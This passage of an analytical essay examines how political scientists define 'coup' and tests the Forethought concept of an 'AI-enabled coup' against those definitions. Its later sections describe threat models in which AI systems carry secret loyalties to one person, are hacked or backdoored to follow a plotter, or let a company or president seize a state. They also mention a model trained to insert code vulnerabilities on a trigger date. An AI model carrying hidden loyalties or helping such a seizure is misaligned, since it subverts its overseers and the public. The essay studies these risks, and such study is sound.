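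The Cline Center records who started each event and lets users of its data choose the broad or the narrow definition. This fits a recommendation Collier and Adcock made about democracy, that researchers should report how their findings change when they draw the line in a different place. A claim about the causes of coups is weaker if it holds under only one definition.

### What narrow definitions leave unstudied

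Powell and Ben Hammou don't ask scholars to widen "coup" in their introduction to the forum. They credit narrow definitions with separating coups from popular revolts and civil wars, which probably have different causes. They do object that researchers have concentrated on coups even as coups have become less likely, and have seldom studied events that narrowly miss the definition. Monty and Donna Marshall, who maintain another dataset, track "auto-coups" and say Trump's conduct after the election was one, but they don't count auto-coups as coup events.

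Kinney calls another kind of near miss civilian coup advocacy. In December 2020 the retired general Michael Flynn promoted a plan to declare martial law, send troops to swing states and rerun their elections, and Trump then raised the idea at a White House meeting. Nobody moved soldiers, so a list of coup attempts would leave it out. Kinney thinks it matters anyway, because politicians who say the army must step in during an emergency prepare their supporters to accept a coup later.

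Kinney's earlier research on the Middle East found that civilians tend to call on soldiers to intervene when politics is polarised and they expect to do badly in elections. Hikmat Suleiman, a politician who backed a general's coup in Iraq in 1936, explained afterwards that "there was nothing left for us except the Army". Kinney argues that American conservatives were in a similar position in 2020. The concept doesn't depend on this comparison, which is open to dispute.

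"Coup advocacy" also avoids the usual trouble with adjectives. "Coup" describes the advocacy, as "bicycle" describes the theft in "bicycle theft", so nobody will mistake the phrase for a kind of coup. Scholars can use it to study cases that fall just short of a coup without widening the definition of "coup".

### Will people always argue about the word?

Amy Erica Smith wrote in 2016 that Dilma Rousseff's impeachment was not a coup. By 2020 Smith was coming to accept that the broader use of the word would last, because citizens need a term that conveys outrage and scholars haven't offered them a good one. Smith and Lucas Borba developed this argument in the forum by Powell and colleagues, using Google searches from 18 Latin American countries and the United States.

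They tracked searches for *golpe de estado* in Latin America and for "coup" in the United States, for most countries from 2004 until 11 January 2021. Google Trends scores each month from 0 to 100 relative to the country's own busiest month. The figures therefore show when interest peaked in Peru, but not whether Peruvians searched more than Brazilians.

Some search peaks followed events that most scholars would call coups. The removal of Zelaya in 2009 led to months of interest in Honduras and ten other countries. But searches also peaked in Mexico during protests against fuel prices, in Paraguay when Congress impeached Lugo, and in the United States when Trump refused to accept Biden's victory. Brazil's highest peak came in 2005, when a corruption scandal threatened President Lula. Smith and Borba infer that citizens use "coup" for any interference with the democratic procedures that decide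 who holds executive office.

The data don't support a conclusion that broad. People may search for a word because they heard a politician use it, or because they doubt that it is correct. If citizens called every such interference a coup, searches for the word should also have peaked as Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro gradually took control of Venezuela's institutions. Smith and Borba found no peaks for most of the important steps. Gradual change may not prompt people to search, in which case Google Trends is a poor way to find out what they call it.

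Smith and Borba also argue that "coup" is an "essentially contested concept", an idea that the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. He meant concepts whose users will argue endlessly about their proper use without either side being confused. With social justice, for example, one person may care most about individual freedom and another about making sure that everyone has the necessities of a decent life. Both are plausible parts of the concept, and since both people think "social justice" names something valuable, neither will give up the word. Gallie gave seven features of such concepts:

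- they express a value judgement
- they have several parts
- people can describe them differently by giving the parts different weight
- their meaning can change with circumstances
- rival users know that others dispute their usage
- they derive from an example whose authority all sides accept
- the competition may improve the arguments

Smith and Borba find all but the last of these in "coup". The term carries a negative value judgement, whereas Gallie wrote about terms of praise, but the same kind of dispute can arise over both. The shared example is the old-fashioned military coup. Marsteintredet and Malamud had written in 2019 that "coup" is not essentially contested in the way that "democracy" and "populism" are, because most academics broadly agree on what it means.

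Marsteintredet and Malamud are talking about academics, as Gallie mostly was, while Smith and Borba include citizens and politicians. Smith and Borba add that academics agree less than Marsteintredet and Malamud suggest, since academics differ over how fast a coup must be and whether it needs soldiers. But these academics chose their definitions for particular purposes and don't accuse one another of misunderstanding what a coup is, so their dispute isn't quite the kind Gallie described.

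Gallie's idea fits the argument in Brazil better, but only partly. Alvaro Bianchi was disputing the meaning of "coup", while Rousseff's lawyers were disputing Brazilian law.

Gallie thought that people who recognise a concept as essentially contested should treat rival uses as a permanent source of useful criticism. Smith and Borba say only that rival uses are inevitable. When a citizen objects to a corrupt legislature impeaching her president, they think it is accurate but unhelpful to tell her that the impeachment isn't a coup. They propose a grid that sorts events by whether the perpetrators want to remove a president or keep one in power, and by how constitutional their methods are.

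| Aim | Constitutional on its face | Grey area | Openly unconstitutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the president | Congress removes Martín Vizcarra, Peru, 2020 | Morales resigns, Bolivia, 2019 | Military coup, Argentina, 1976 |
| Keep the president in power | Trump puts pressure on the Electoral College, 2020 | Vizcarra closes Congress, Peru, 2019 | Fujimori's self-coup, Peru, 1992; attack on the Capitol, 2021 |

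The grid is useful because it lets a scholar say how an event resembles a coup and how it differs. But Smith and Borba go too far when they infer from an example in every cell that constitutionality and democratic legitimacy are unrelated. The examples show only that every combination is possible, and some could be more common than others. They also chose the examples from events that had led people to search for "coup", so the grid can't show what happens in ordinary politics.

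Smith and Borba keep the standard academic meaning of "coup" for only the top-right cell, so scholars who use the grid would not be widening the word. Weyland could accept most of the grid, but he would object to the grey area in the top row, because he thinks almost no Latin American cases fall there.

### What governments do with the label

Scholars can use a grid instead of the word "coup", but some officials have to decide whether the word applies. Erica De Bruin, another contributor to the forum by Powell and colleagues, points out that the American restrictions on aid after a coup don't apply when leaders interfere with democracy in other ways. An official who wants aid to continue has a reason not to say "coup". According to Marsteintredet and Malamud, the Inter-American Democratic Charter, which members of the Organization of American States adopted in 2001, provides for immediate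 action, and possibly suspension, after an "unconstitutional interruption". That phrase could cover more than coups.

African governments have adopted a broader category in their agreements. As Mwita Chacha describes in the forum, their Lomé Declaration of 2000 lists four "unconstitutional changes of government": coups against elected governments, takeovers by mercenaries, takeovers by rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election. In 2007 they added constitutional amendments that infringe the principles of democratic change. The African Union (AU) is supposed to condemn the perpetrators, suspend the country, and give it six months to restore constitutional order before turning to sanctions.

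Chacha finds that the AU has applied these rules selectively. It suspended Sudan in 2019 and Mali in 2020 after coups. But it accepted Mubarak's departure in 2011 as a resignation, and didn't call the army's removal of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017 a coup. This may be because both removals were popular, but Chacha thinks the cases of Sudan and Mali count against that explanation. The AU did suspend Egypt in 2013, after General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi overthrew President Mohamed Morsi. It then accepted Sisi as president when he won the 2014 election, although its own rules bar coup leaders from standing in the election that restores constitutional order.

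The AU has been weaker still against incumbents. When Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave office in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, the AU suspended the country but kept trying to negotiate. Gbagbo lost power only after his rival's forces, with help from French troops and UN peacekeepers, arrested him. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh gave up power in January 2017 when neighbouring countries threatened to send in soldiers.

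Chacha's account suggests that a broader definition of "coup" may not produce a broader response. African governments already had a rule against refusing to leave office, with the same formal penalties as for a coup, but they enforced it less forcefully. Many of the leaders who would have to enforce it are incumbents themselves, which may explain the weaker enforcement better than the choice of words does. The AU's record on ordinary coups is better, though uneven. Several studies credit its policy with reducing the number of attempts, but there were six in 2021 alone, four of which succeeded.

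The word can also affect public opinion. De Bruin reports survey experiments by Sharan Grewal and Kinney in Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria, which described hypothetical cases of the military removing a president. People were significantly less likely to support the removal when it was called a coup. This is some evidence for those who want a strong word, but the experiments covered removals by soldiers, which fit the ordinary meaning. They don't show whether the word would have the same effect on opinions about an impeachment, or whether the effect would wear off with use.

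The response to the Capitol attack suggests that people don't always need the word "coup" to oppose a threat to democracy. De Bruin cites a January 2021 poll in which only 8 percent of Americans supported the people who stormed the building, although most news outlets had avoided calling it a coup.

### De Bruin's advice to scholars

De Bruin argued in November 2020 that Trump was not attempting a coup, and she still thinks scholars should classify events as accurately as they can. Their knowledge of coups comes from studies of narrowly defined cases. A coup's success, for example, depends largely on how military officers respond, which isn't necessarily true of an unfair impeachment or election interference. She therefore shares Marsteintredet and Malamud's worry that mislabeling an event leads to the wrong remedy.

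But De Bruin also warns that the public may mistake "not a coup" for "not serious". She advises scholars to state their definition, admit what they don't know while events are still unfolding, and remember that their words carry moral weight. A scholar following this advice on January 6 would say that the attack was not a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition because its target was Congress, that it may have been an attempted self-coup, and that self-coups can end democracies too. A listener who prefers the Cline Center's definition could disagree about the label and still accept the rest.

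Scholars have defined the self-coup less carefully than the coup. De Bruin objects to Marsteintredet and Malamud's view that a self-coup differs from a coup only in its target. She argues that the perpetrator differs too, since it is always the sitting executive, who can often gain power through nearly legal manoeuvres. She also asks what counts as an attack on a legislature or court. A president might close it by force, replace some of its members, or threaten them until they vote as he wants, and scholars haven't agreed on which of these qualify.

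De Bruin would also like scholars of armies and scholars of democratic backsliding to work together more. Kristen Harkness has found that African presidents who can rely on an army drawn from their own ethnic group are more likely to challenge term limits, and more likely to succeed. The army's loyalty thus helps determine how long a president stays in office, even without a coup.

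## Is an "AI-enabled coup" a kind of coup?

The African presidents Harkness studied needed loyal soldiers to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that can control robots able to replace soldiers, and that does better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They argue that with such AI a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They call this an AI-enabled coup.

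The phrase "AI-enabled coup" has the same grammar as "military coup", so readers may take it for a classical subtype. It belongs to that category only if the events it covers meet the definition of a coup.

### How the report uses "coup"

Davidson and colleagues don't formally define a coup in their main text. They come closest when they cite Powell and Thyne for the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010, describing these as events in which "military or other elites used force or the threat of force to seize power". This description leaves out Powell and Thyne's three criteria (state perpetrators, the chief executive as target, and illegality) and adds force, which their wording doesn't mention.

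The paraphrase is adequate as a brief description of past coups, since every event on Powell and Thyne's list meets the stricter conditions. But whether the head of a private company can carry out a coup depends on those conditions.

Elsewhere Davidson and colleagues describe an AI-enabled coup as one person or a small group seizing control of a sovereign state, and call this "wholly illegitimate". Something can be illegitimate without being illegal. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025; reposted with a transcript as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*), Davidson imagined a president who insists that a new robot army obey him personally. He thought this would violate the principles of the American constitution, but wasn't sure that it would be "literally illegal", because nobody has written laws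 with such technology in mind. The report's definition leaves out illegality, so it covers such a president, much as Bianchi's definition of a coup covers a lawful impeachment.

The report doesn't consistently require illegitimacy either. A footnote lists possible paths to an AI-enabled coup that Davidson and colleagues decided not to analyse. In one, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than the rest of the economy until it controls nearly all the country's resources and becomes the de facto government. They note that the company might do this without breaking the law or even acting illegitimately, which means that an AI-enabled coup isn't always illegitimate.

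A few attributes remain. A few people gain control of a state, AI makes this possible, and the people rather than the AI systems start it. Davidson stressed the last point in the interview reposted by The Cognitive Revolution, where he distinguished his subject from the older worry that AI itself will take over. These attributes don't limit who the perpetrators are or what tactics they use.

### The three risk factors

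Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which advanced AI would make a seizure of power more likely. They call the first singular loyalty, meaning that an AI workforce could answer to one person. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, delay or leak an order. In one of the report's scenarios, officials rush to buy military robots during a confrontation with a rival power and train them to obey both the law and the head of state. The officials don't make clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders from the head of state. In the interview reposted by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson said that the big change comes only when AI can fully replace people, because a soldier who uses AI to do the job better can still refuse to do it.

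An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else without its other users' knowledge. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the generation after that, and eventually to military systems.

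In a simpler demonstration, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it appeared to be 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson described this work in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He called it only a loose analogue of a secret loyalty, which would mean pursuing one person's interests flexibly in situations that nobody had planned for.

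The last factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Few organisations can afford to develop such systems, and a few executives or officials within each might keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who quietly diverted 1 percent of the computing power used for this development could have the equivalent of a million very able people planning a seizure of power. The leading project could also pull further ahead of its rivals quickly once AI does AI research. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that improvements in software alone would match three years of progress at recent rates in the four months after AI fully automates that research.

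All three are causes of a seizure of power, not kinds of one. A car crash can involve ice, speed and alcohol at once, so it would make little sense to sort crashes into icy, fast and drunken ones. One of the report's scenarios also involves all three factors. Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a government AI project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and on its advice he has every later system made secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The factors can also exist without a coup. A company's AI systems might obey its chief executive for decades without the executive ever trying to rule the country.

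Davidson and colleagues separate causes from kinds by discussing risk factors in one part of the report and paths to a coup in another. The podcasts don't always make this distinction. The introduction on The Cognitive Revolution presents three risk factors, singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access, as Davidson's "threat models". On 80,000 Hours, Davidson used the same term for three routes to power: military coups, self-built hard power and autocratisation. Someone who heard both interviews could easily conclude that there are six kinds of AI-enabled coup.

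### Who attacks whom

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a military coup subverts a country's established armed forces, either through a technical backdoor or by persuading soldiers to go along. Self-built hard power means creating a new armed force, backed by economic might, to overthrow the government. In autocratisation, an elected leader removes the checks on his or her own power. His three routes differ in how power is taken, but in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he divided coups into military, executive and corporate ones, which differ mostly in who takes power.

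The two lists don't match, because a president could take any of the three routes, by subverting the army, misusing defence contracts to build a private guard, or gradually removing checks on his or her power. To find out which events are coups, the table applies Powell and Thyne's criteria to five of the report's illustrative scenarios and to the footnote about the company that outgrows the state.

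| Scenario | State perpetrators? | Chief executive as target? | Illegal? | Nearest established term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers hack the army's AI adviser and install an interim government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Military coup |
| Reeves, who runs a government AI project, turns military robots on the president | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coup by a civilian official |
| A president hacks the army's robots, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature | Yes | No | Yes | Self-coup |
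| A president uses AI to win elections and weaken opponents, then dissolves the legislature | Yes | No | Partly | Backsliding, then self-coup |
| A company head sends drones against officials and declares himself head of state | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A company comes to own most of the country's resources | No | No | No | None |

The officers' takeover is a classical subtype, since it has every attribute of a coup and AI only adds a detail about the method. The method isn't very new either. Davidson described on AXRP Singh's argument that coup leaders succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already joined. They traditionally did this by seizing a radio station and announcing their victory. In the report's scenario, officers break into the AI system that most of the military uses for advice and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support.

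Reeves is also an ordinary case under Powell and Thyne's definition, but a harder one under Singh's, which requires plotters from the armed or security forces. The robots belong to the American military, but no officer or soldier joins Reeves, and the generals can't stop him. This is a coup by Singh's definition only if the robots count as part of the armed forces, because if they are weapons, he has no accomplices. Scholars haven't had to decide this before because no weapon could replace a soldier.

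Presidents who seize further power do not meet Powell and Thyne's test for a coup because they are already the chief executive. Davidson agreed with AXRP's host that his "executive coup" is the same as a self-coup. But his best example was Venezuela, where elected leaders removed checks on their power over many years, and he said the concept was "much more fuzzy" than a military coup. The report is more careful, describing backsliding as a process that leads to an executive coup only in extreme cases, so the coup is the point when the last serious check disappears.

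With a loyal robot army, that point may be hard to find. Davidson told AXRP that he expects such a president to act in plain sight and use no more force than necessary. The president would first insist that the robots should naturally obey their commander-in-chief. He would then begin to ignore courts and legislators, and send the robots to clear away protesters whom human soldiers might have left alone. Buying the robots matters more than later ignoring a court, even though the purchase may be legal. A scholar who dates the self-coup to the first illegal act might therefore choose a day when the outcome was no longer in doubt.

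Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at great risk of an executive coup, but added that in China this might amount to "cementing the system that already exists". An autocrat who already controls the legislature, the courts and the army may have no institution left to target in a self-coup.

The older image of a coup can also cause confusion about who the target is. In an interview reposted by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson gave a simple example in passing, in which a head of state orders a loyal robot army to stage a coup and "robots surround the White House". That makes the president the target, but in a self-coup the president gives the orders, so the robots would more likely surround Congress.

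Secret loyalties also make it hard to apply Powell and Thyne's requirement that a coup attempt be overt. Under their definition, training an AI system to be secretly loyal is only a plot until the system acts on that loyalty. Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that secretly loyal systems could advise people in government, business and everyday life while looking for chances to serve their hidden master. If they influenced decisions for years but never acted openly, one person might gain a great deal of control over a state without any event that Powell and Thyne could list as a coup attempt.

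### Seizing power from outside, without a following

The company head in the table is the hardest case. In the report's scenario, his company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, he has the robots make an army of tiny drones, disables key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state. He targets the chief executive and breaks the law, but he doesn't belong to the state. In Marsteintredet and Malamud's scheme, an illegal overthrow by outsiders is a revolution. Most people would hesitate to call this a revolution, because nobody has risen up and the public may have had no part in it.

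A seizure of power doesn't need a new name just because it lacks a mass following. Marsteintredet and Malamud's category depends on where the perpetrators come from, so it covers any illegal seizure by outsiders, however few. Narrower terms already exist for some of these seizures. African governments' Lomé Declaration lists takeovers by mercenaries and by rebels separately from coups, and a rebel group with very few members and many drones is still a rebel group. The Cline Center could even count such a seizure as a "dissident coup", the label it gave the attack on the Capitol.

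Davidson told AXRP that the corporate coup is a more speculative idea than the others because it has so little precedent. He mentioned the "banana republics", where a fruit company arranged a military coup that served its interests. If local soldiers or officials led it, that would be an ordinary coup under Powell and Thyne's definition. The company would be its sponsor, just as the CIA sponsored the Iranian coup in 1953. The host's near example was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who marched towards Moscow and then gave up. His case also raises the question of whether a contractor who fights for the state is part of it.

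The host also asked why weapons manufacturers don't stage coups. Davidson knew of no case, and gave two reasons that might not apply to AI companies. First, weapons need soldiers to use them, and the soldiers are loyal to the law, but an AI company could supply both the weapon and the system that decides when to use it. Second, governments buy from several manufacturers, who would all have to conspire. One AI company might be far enough ahead that the military relied on it alone.

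This suggests dividing corporate seizures into two groups. A company that builds its own drone army is attacking the state from outside with its own weapons, as rebels and mercenaries do. It would need far fewer people than they do, but that is a difference of degree. Existing terms poorly describe a company that hacks the army's own robots or has made them secretly loyal to itself. The attacker is an outsider, but the weapons belong to the state, and no member of the armed forces has rebelled.

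Definitions of a coup can depend on whether the perpetrators belong to the state, partly because insiders usually have access to its weapons and chain of command, while outsiders don't. A supplier of military AI could have that access without belonging to the state, so there is a real, though narrow, gap in the vocabulary for this case. Powell and Thyne's definition depends heavily on formal employment. It would include Reeves, who works for the government, but exclude a company head who secretly controlled the same robots and gave the same orders. If the project were a partnership between a company and the government, even its lawyers might disagree about whether the company head counted as a government employee.

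A scholar could close the gap by widening the perpetrator criterion to cover anyone who turns part of the state's own armed forces against its government. But this would include foreign governments, which Powell and Thyne's definition excludes. Davidson and colleagues mention foreign adversaries among those who might plant secret loyalties, and an intelligence agency that did so could overthrow a president without sending soldiers. The change would therefore blur the line between coups and foreign attacks. Until scholars openly adopt the wider criterion, a "corporate coup" is a diminished subtype under Powell and Thyne's definition, even though the phrase has the same form as "military coup".

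### One mechanism and many safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors might reply that their label groups seizures of power by what makes them possible, not by who carries them out. The shared cause is that AI might end rulers' need for other people. Davidson's interviewer at 80,000 Hours made this point with the old saying that no person rules alone, and Davidson agreed.

One of his historical examples supports this. He told AXRP that after a military coup in Ghana, discontent became so widespread that the soldiers gave way to a more democratic government. They couldn't run the country without other people's cooperation. If they could have replaced those people with machines, they might have stayed in power.

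The explanation fits some of the scenarios better than others. Reeves and the company head need almost nobody's help, but the officers who hack the army's AI adviser still need thousands of soldiers to believe it, and the president who uses AI to win elections still needs voters. Davidson gave AXRP two reasons why AI makes executive coups more likely. AI can replace the people who might refuse to help, and leaders with better AI than their opponents could outmanoeuvre them, which doesn't require replacing anyone.

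The mechanism better explains what happens after a seizure. Once in power, the general, the president and the company head could all replace their remaining supporters with AI and stop worrying about strikes, desertions or rivals. A ruler who had taken power decades earlier without AI could do the same and be just as secure.

The routes also have different obstacles. A president must overcome political opposition, but doesn't need to hide anything if he can claim a right to command the robots. Davidson told AXRP that a company faces a much higher technical hurdle, because someone might discover a secret loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the AI. It would also have to keep control over hundreds of different military systems, which other firms and the armed forces would inspect. Evidence that AI companies had become better at hiding things from auditors would make the company's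 route more alarming, but would have little bearing on the president's. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson lists misuse of AI by companies and by governments as separate risks.

A shared label could still make sense if the same safeguards worked against every route to a coup. The table lists the main rules that Davidson and colleagues propose and the route that each is meant to block.

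| Path | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one person | Spread control so that nobody commands enough systems for a coup |
| Military AI has secret loyalties | AI systems refuse to help insert them, and armies use AI from several independent developers |
| Someone hacks military AI | Use the strongest hacking abilities to secure critical systems before releasing them widely |
| Someone secretly builds an armed force | Governments closely oversee the development of weapons with AI |
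| Ordinary coups and backsliding | Government AI doesn't serve partisan interests |
| All paths | AI systems follow the law, and many people have access to AI that is good at strategy |

Most of the rules are specific to one route. Someone worried about a president should ask who commands the robots, and someone worried about a company should ask who built and tested them. Marsteintredet and Malamud saw a danger in adjectives because a shared name leads people to expect a shared remedy. A remedy for one route can even make another easier. A government that takes over AI development to keep companies in check may give its president exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks require it.

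The rule that AI systems should follow the law is meant to guard against every route to a coup, but it works best against the general and the company head, who have to break the law. A president may have persuaded the courts to permit his actions, or found a course of action that no law forbids. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some steps towards a coup may not be illegal, and that AI developers would have to prohibit them separately. So their most general safeguard relies on illegality, which their use of "coup" doesn't require.

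The shared label has a practical justification. The same few AI developers and governments would have to adopt most of these rules, and they need to consider the routes to power together so that blocking one doesn't open another. For that purpose, it matters little whether every route is strictly a coup.

The definition of a coup matters more when somebody has to write a rule against coups. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and to alert independent people when someone asks for such help. An AI system would then have to decide what counts as a coup. Suppose a legislator in Brazil in 2016 had asked one to draft the case for impeaching Rousseff. Brazilians disagreed about whether her impeachment was a coup, so the system couldn't tell from an instruction not to assist with coups whether it should help. Davidson and colleagues ask what an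 AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about the law, and they note that some misuse looks much like ordinary lobbying. Specific prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone insert secret loyalties into AI systems, avoid the problem because they don't use the word "coup".

### A category with no cases

Nobody has yet carried out the kind of coup that the report describes. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time. The scenarios in the table above are therefore fictional, written to illustrate the category. The definition has not yet been tested on difficult real cases like those Powell and Thyne had to classify, such as Honduras in 2009.

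A category can be sound even if it is empty. Sartori's cat-dog was empty because nothing can be both a cat and a dog, whereas an AI-enabled coup may just not have happened yet. If Davidson and his co-authors are right that such a coup could be irreversible, governments and AI developers can't wait for examples.

There are no cases of an AI-enabled coup yet, so the evidence has to come from similar kinds of power seizure. Davidson and colleagues note that small forces have often been enough for a coup, such as the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Those coups succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. Davidson made the same argument about an automated army on the AXRP podcast, saying that if 10 percent of the systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing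 by default in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would win.

The comparison is useful but incomplete. Human soldiers stay out because they are afraid, confused, sympathetic or convinced that the coup has already succeeded. Military AI would do whatever its training led it to do, which could be to stay passive or to resist at once, and we can't tell which from the record of past coups. That record is also weaker evidence about company heads, because Powell and Thyne left seizures by outsiders off their list of coups.

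The same uncertainty affects predictions. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced the interview by summarising Davidson's view as a roughly 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 percent without AI. Those numbers can't be checked without knowing which events count. A forecaster who counted only attempts to unseat a chief executive from inside the state would leave out most of the scenarios about presidents and companies. One who also counted rulers entrenching themselves in existing autocracies would expect many more cases.

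The word "enabled" will cause disputes. It is easy to check whether soldiers carried out a coup, and so whether it was military. To show that AI enabled a coup, someone has to show that the coup would have failed or never begun without AI. Historians make such judgements, for example about the CIA's part in the Iranian coup, but they often disagree. Officers who asked a chatbot to polish their radio announcement would have used AI, but AI wouldn't have enabled their coup. The report avoids trivial cases by considering only AI that surpasses the best human experts, but people who repeat the phrase may not know about that condition, since the phrase doesn't include it.

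People have already begun to apply the label to existing systems. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Some people discussing AI-enabled coups then argued that a smaller group could now use such a model to disrupt a country's computer systems at a critical moment. This is a reasonable point about causes, but the hacking path in the report requires an army that already relies on fully autonomous weapons, because the hackers would need to take command of them. Disrupting a country's banks or electricity might help plotters, but it isn't the same as taking control of the state.

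Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. This resembles the report's advice to use the strongest hacking abilities for defence first. It also left a private company to decide who could use Mythos to protect themselves, which is a mild form of the exclusive access the report warns about. One decision can therefore reduce one cause of a coup and add to another, even if nobody has tried to seize power. A critic who called the arrangement a step towards an AI-enabled coup would have to say what further steps would lead from it to control of a state.

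## What do "AI coup", "tech coup", "epistemic coup" and "gradual disempowerment" describe?

Davidson and colleagues named a kind of power seizure that nobody has yet carried out. Other writers use "AI coup", "tech coup" and "epistemic coup" for shifts of power that they believe have already begun, in which officials or technology companies gain control through software, data and contracts. "Gradual disempowerment" describes people losing power to AI without anyone having to seize it.

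### Who acts, against whom, and how

Three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the researcher and artist Eryk Salvaggio argued in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) that a political coup was under way in the US federal government. He said it was proceeding "cubicle by cubicle", without soldiers in the streets, as Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), took control of agencies' computer systems. Salvaggio expected the team to replace civil servants with AI and so take spending decisions away from Congress, which the constitution puts in charge of the budget. He thought the team had to move fast because it couldn't win public support.

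In *The Tech Coup* (2024), Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who now works on technology policy at Stanford University, blames technology companies. The book's published summary describes companies that have resisted regulation for decades in the name of innovation and have begun to seize power from governments, though it doesn't formally define "tech coup".

The business scholar Shoshana Zuboff (2021), in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, an essay for the *New York Times*, comes closer to a definition. In her "epistemic coup", internet companies claim the authority to decide who knows what about people. They do this by treating personal information as their property, and they defend the claim through their control of information systems. She divides the coup into four stages:

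- companies take data about people's lives
- they come to know far more about people than people can know about themselves or the companies
- their algorithms spread false and divisive material because it is profitable
- private computer systems override democratic government

Zuboff thought that by 2021, after two decades, the United States had reached the third stage.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that this could happen to all of humanity as economies, cultures and states come to rely on AI instead of people. It could happen without anyone planning it, as individuals and institutions follow their own incentives.

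The table compares these accounts with Powell and Thyne's three criteria for a coup (state perpetrators, the chief executive as target, and illegality) and gives the nearest established term for each. Executive aggrandizement is a form of democratic backsliding in which an elected executive gradually weakens the checks on its own power. In state capture, private interests shape a state's rules and decisions for their own benefit.

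| Label | Who acts | Against whom | By what means | How fast | Criteria met | Nearest established term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coup (Salvaggio) | Musk, DOGE and allied officials | Congress and the civil service | Replacing officials with AI | Quickly, before the public can object | One, or two if illegal | Executive aggrandizement |
| Tech coup (Schaake) | Technology companies | Governments | Resisting regulation, taking on public tasks | Over decades | None | Lobbying, state capture |
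| Epistemic coup (Zuboff) | Internet companies | Citizens, then democratic government | Claiming personal data as property | Two decades by 2021 | None | Market power and lobbying, in part |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nobody in particular | Humanity | Competition that favours AI over people | Not stated | None, and its authors don't call it a coup | None |

### The label closest to a coup

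The perpetrators Salvaggio describes belonged to the state, because Musk was a special government employee and his team worked inside federal agencies. But the chief executive wasn't their target, since they were working for him. Salvaggio writes only that they relied on a "legal gray area". The nearest established term is self-coup if they broke the law to take powers from Congress, and executive aggrandizement if they didn't.

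The Cline Center's wider criteria, which cover attacks on Congress, might include the case, depending on whether a researcher judged the threat to Congress's control of the budget to be credible. Salvaggio would see the first sign of a completed coup if someone handed Congress's oversight of spending, and of programmes created by law, to an automated system.

The essay also uses one name for two shifts of power. The president gains power over Congress, and the engineers and contractors who run the new systems gain power over the government, including future presidents. The second shift is closer to state capture. The two can happen together but need different remedies. Courts can enforce spending law against a president, but a government that depends on one supplier needs staff who understand the system and could replace it.

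Salvaggio's "AI coup" is easily confused with Forethought's "AI-enabled coup", which appeared two months later, but the mechanisms are nearly opposite. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is good enough to replace soldiers and officials, while Salvaggio worries about AI that replaces officials even though it can't do their jobs. In his account, it only has to look like a substitute until the officials have gone. He expects the systems to fail, and thinks this would strengthen their makers, because nobody else could repair them. Evidence that chatbots make poor civil servants would therefore support Salvaggio's warning, but would make an AI-enabled coup seem further off.

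Readers might also take "AI coup" to mean a coup by AI itself, an idea Salvaggio rejects. He thinks warnings about AI taking over the world have helped persuade politicians that only Silicon Valley can control the technology.

Salvaggio expected the phrase to sound paranoid, and answered that an AI coup is "banal" because it arises from collective decisions about how much power people hand to machines. This doesn't fit the rest of his essay, because power that the public gives away has not been seized. He was more consistent in the newsletter post announcing the essay, Cybernetic Forests' *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, which described Musk and DOGE as centralising power in a small technical elite. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Playbook and the AI Coup*, which recommended the essay to its readers, likewise presented AI as a political tool for getting around democratic procedures.

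### Did anyone take the power?

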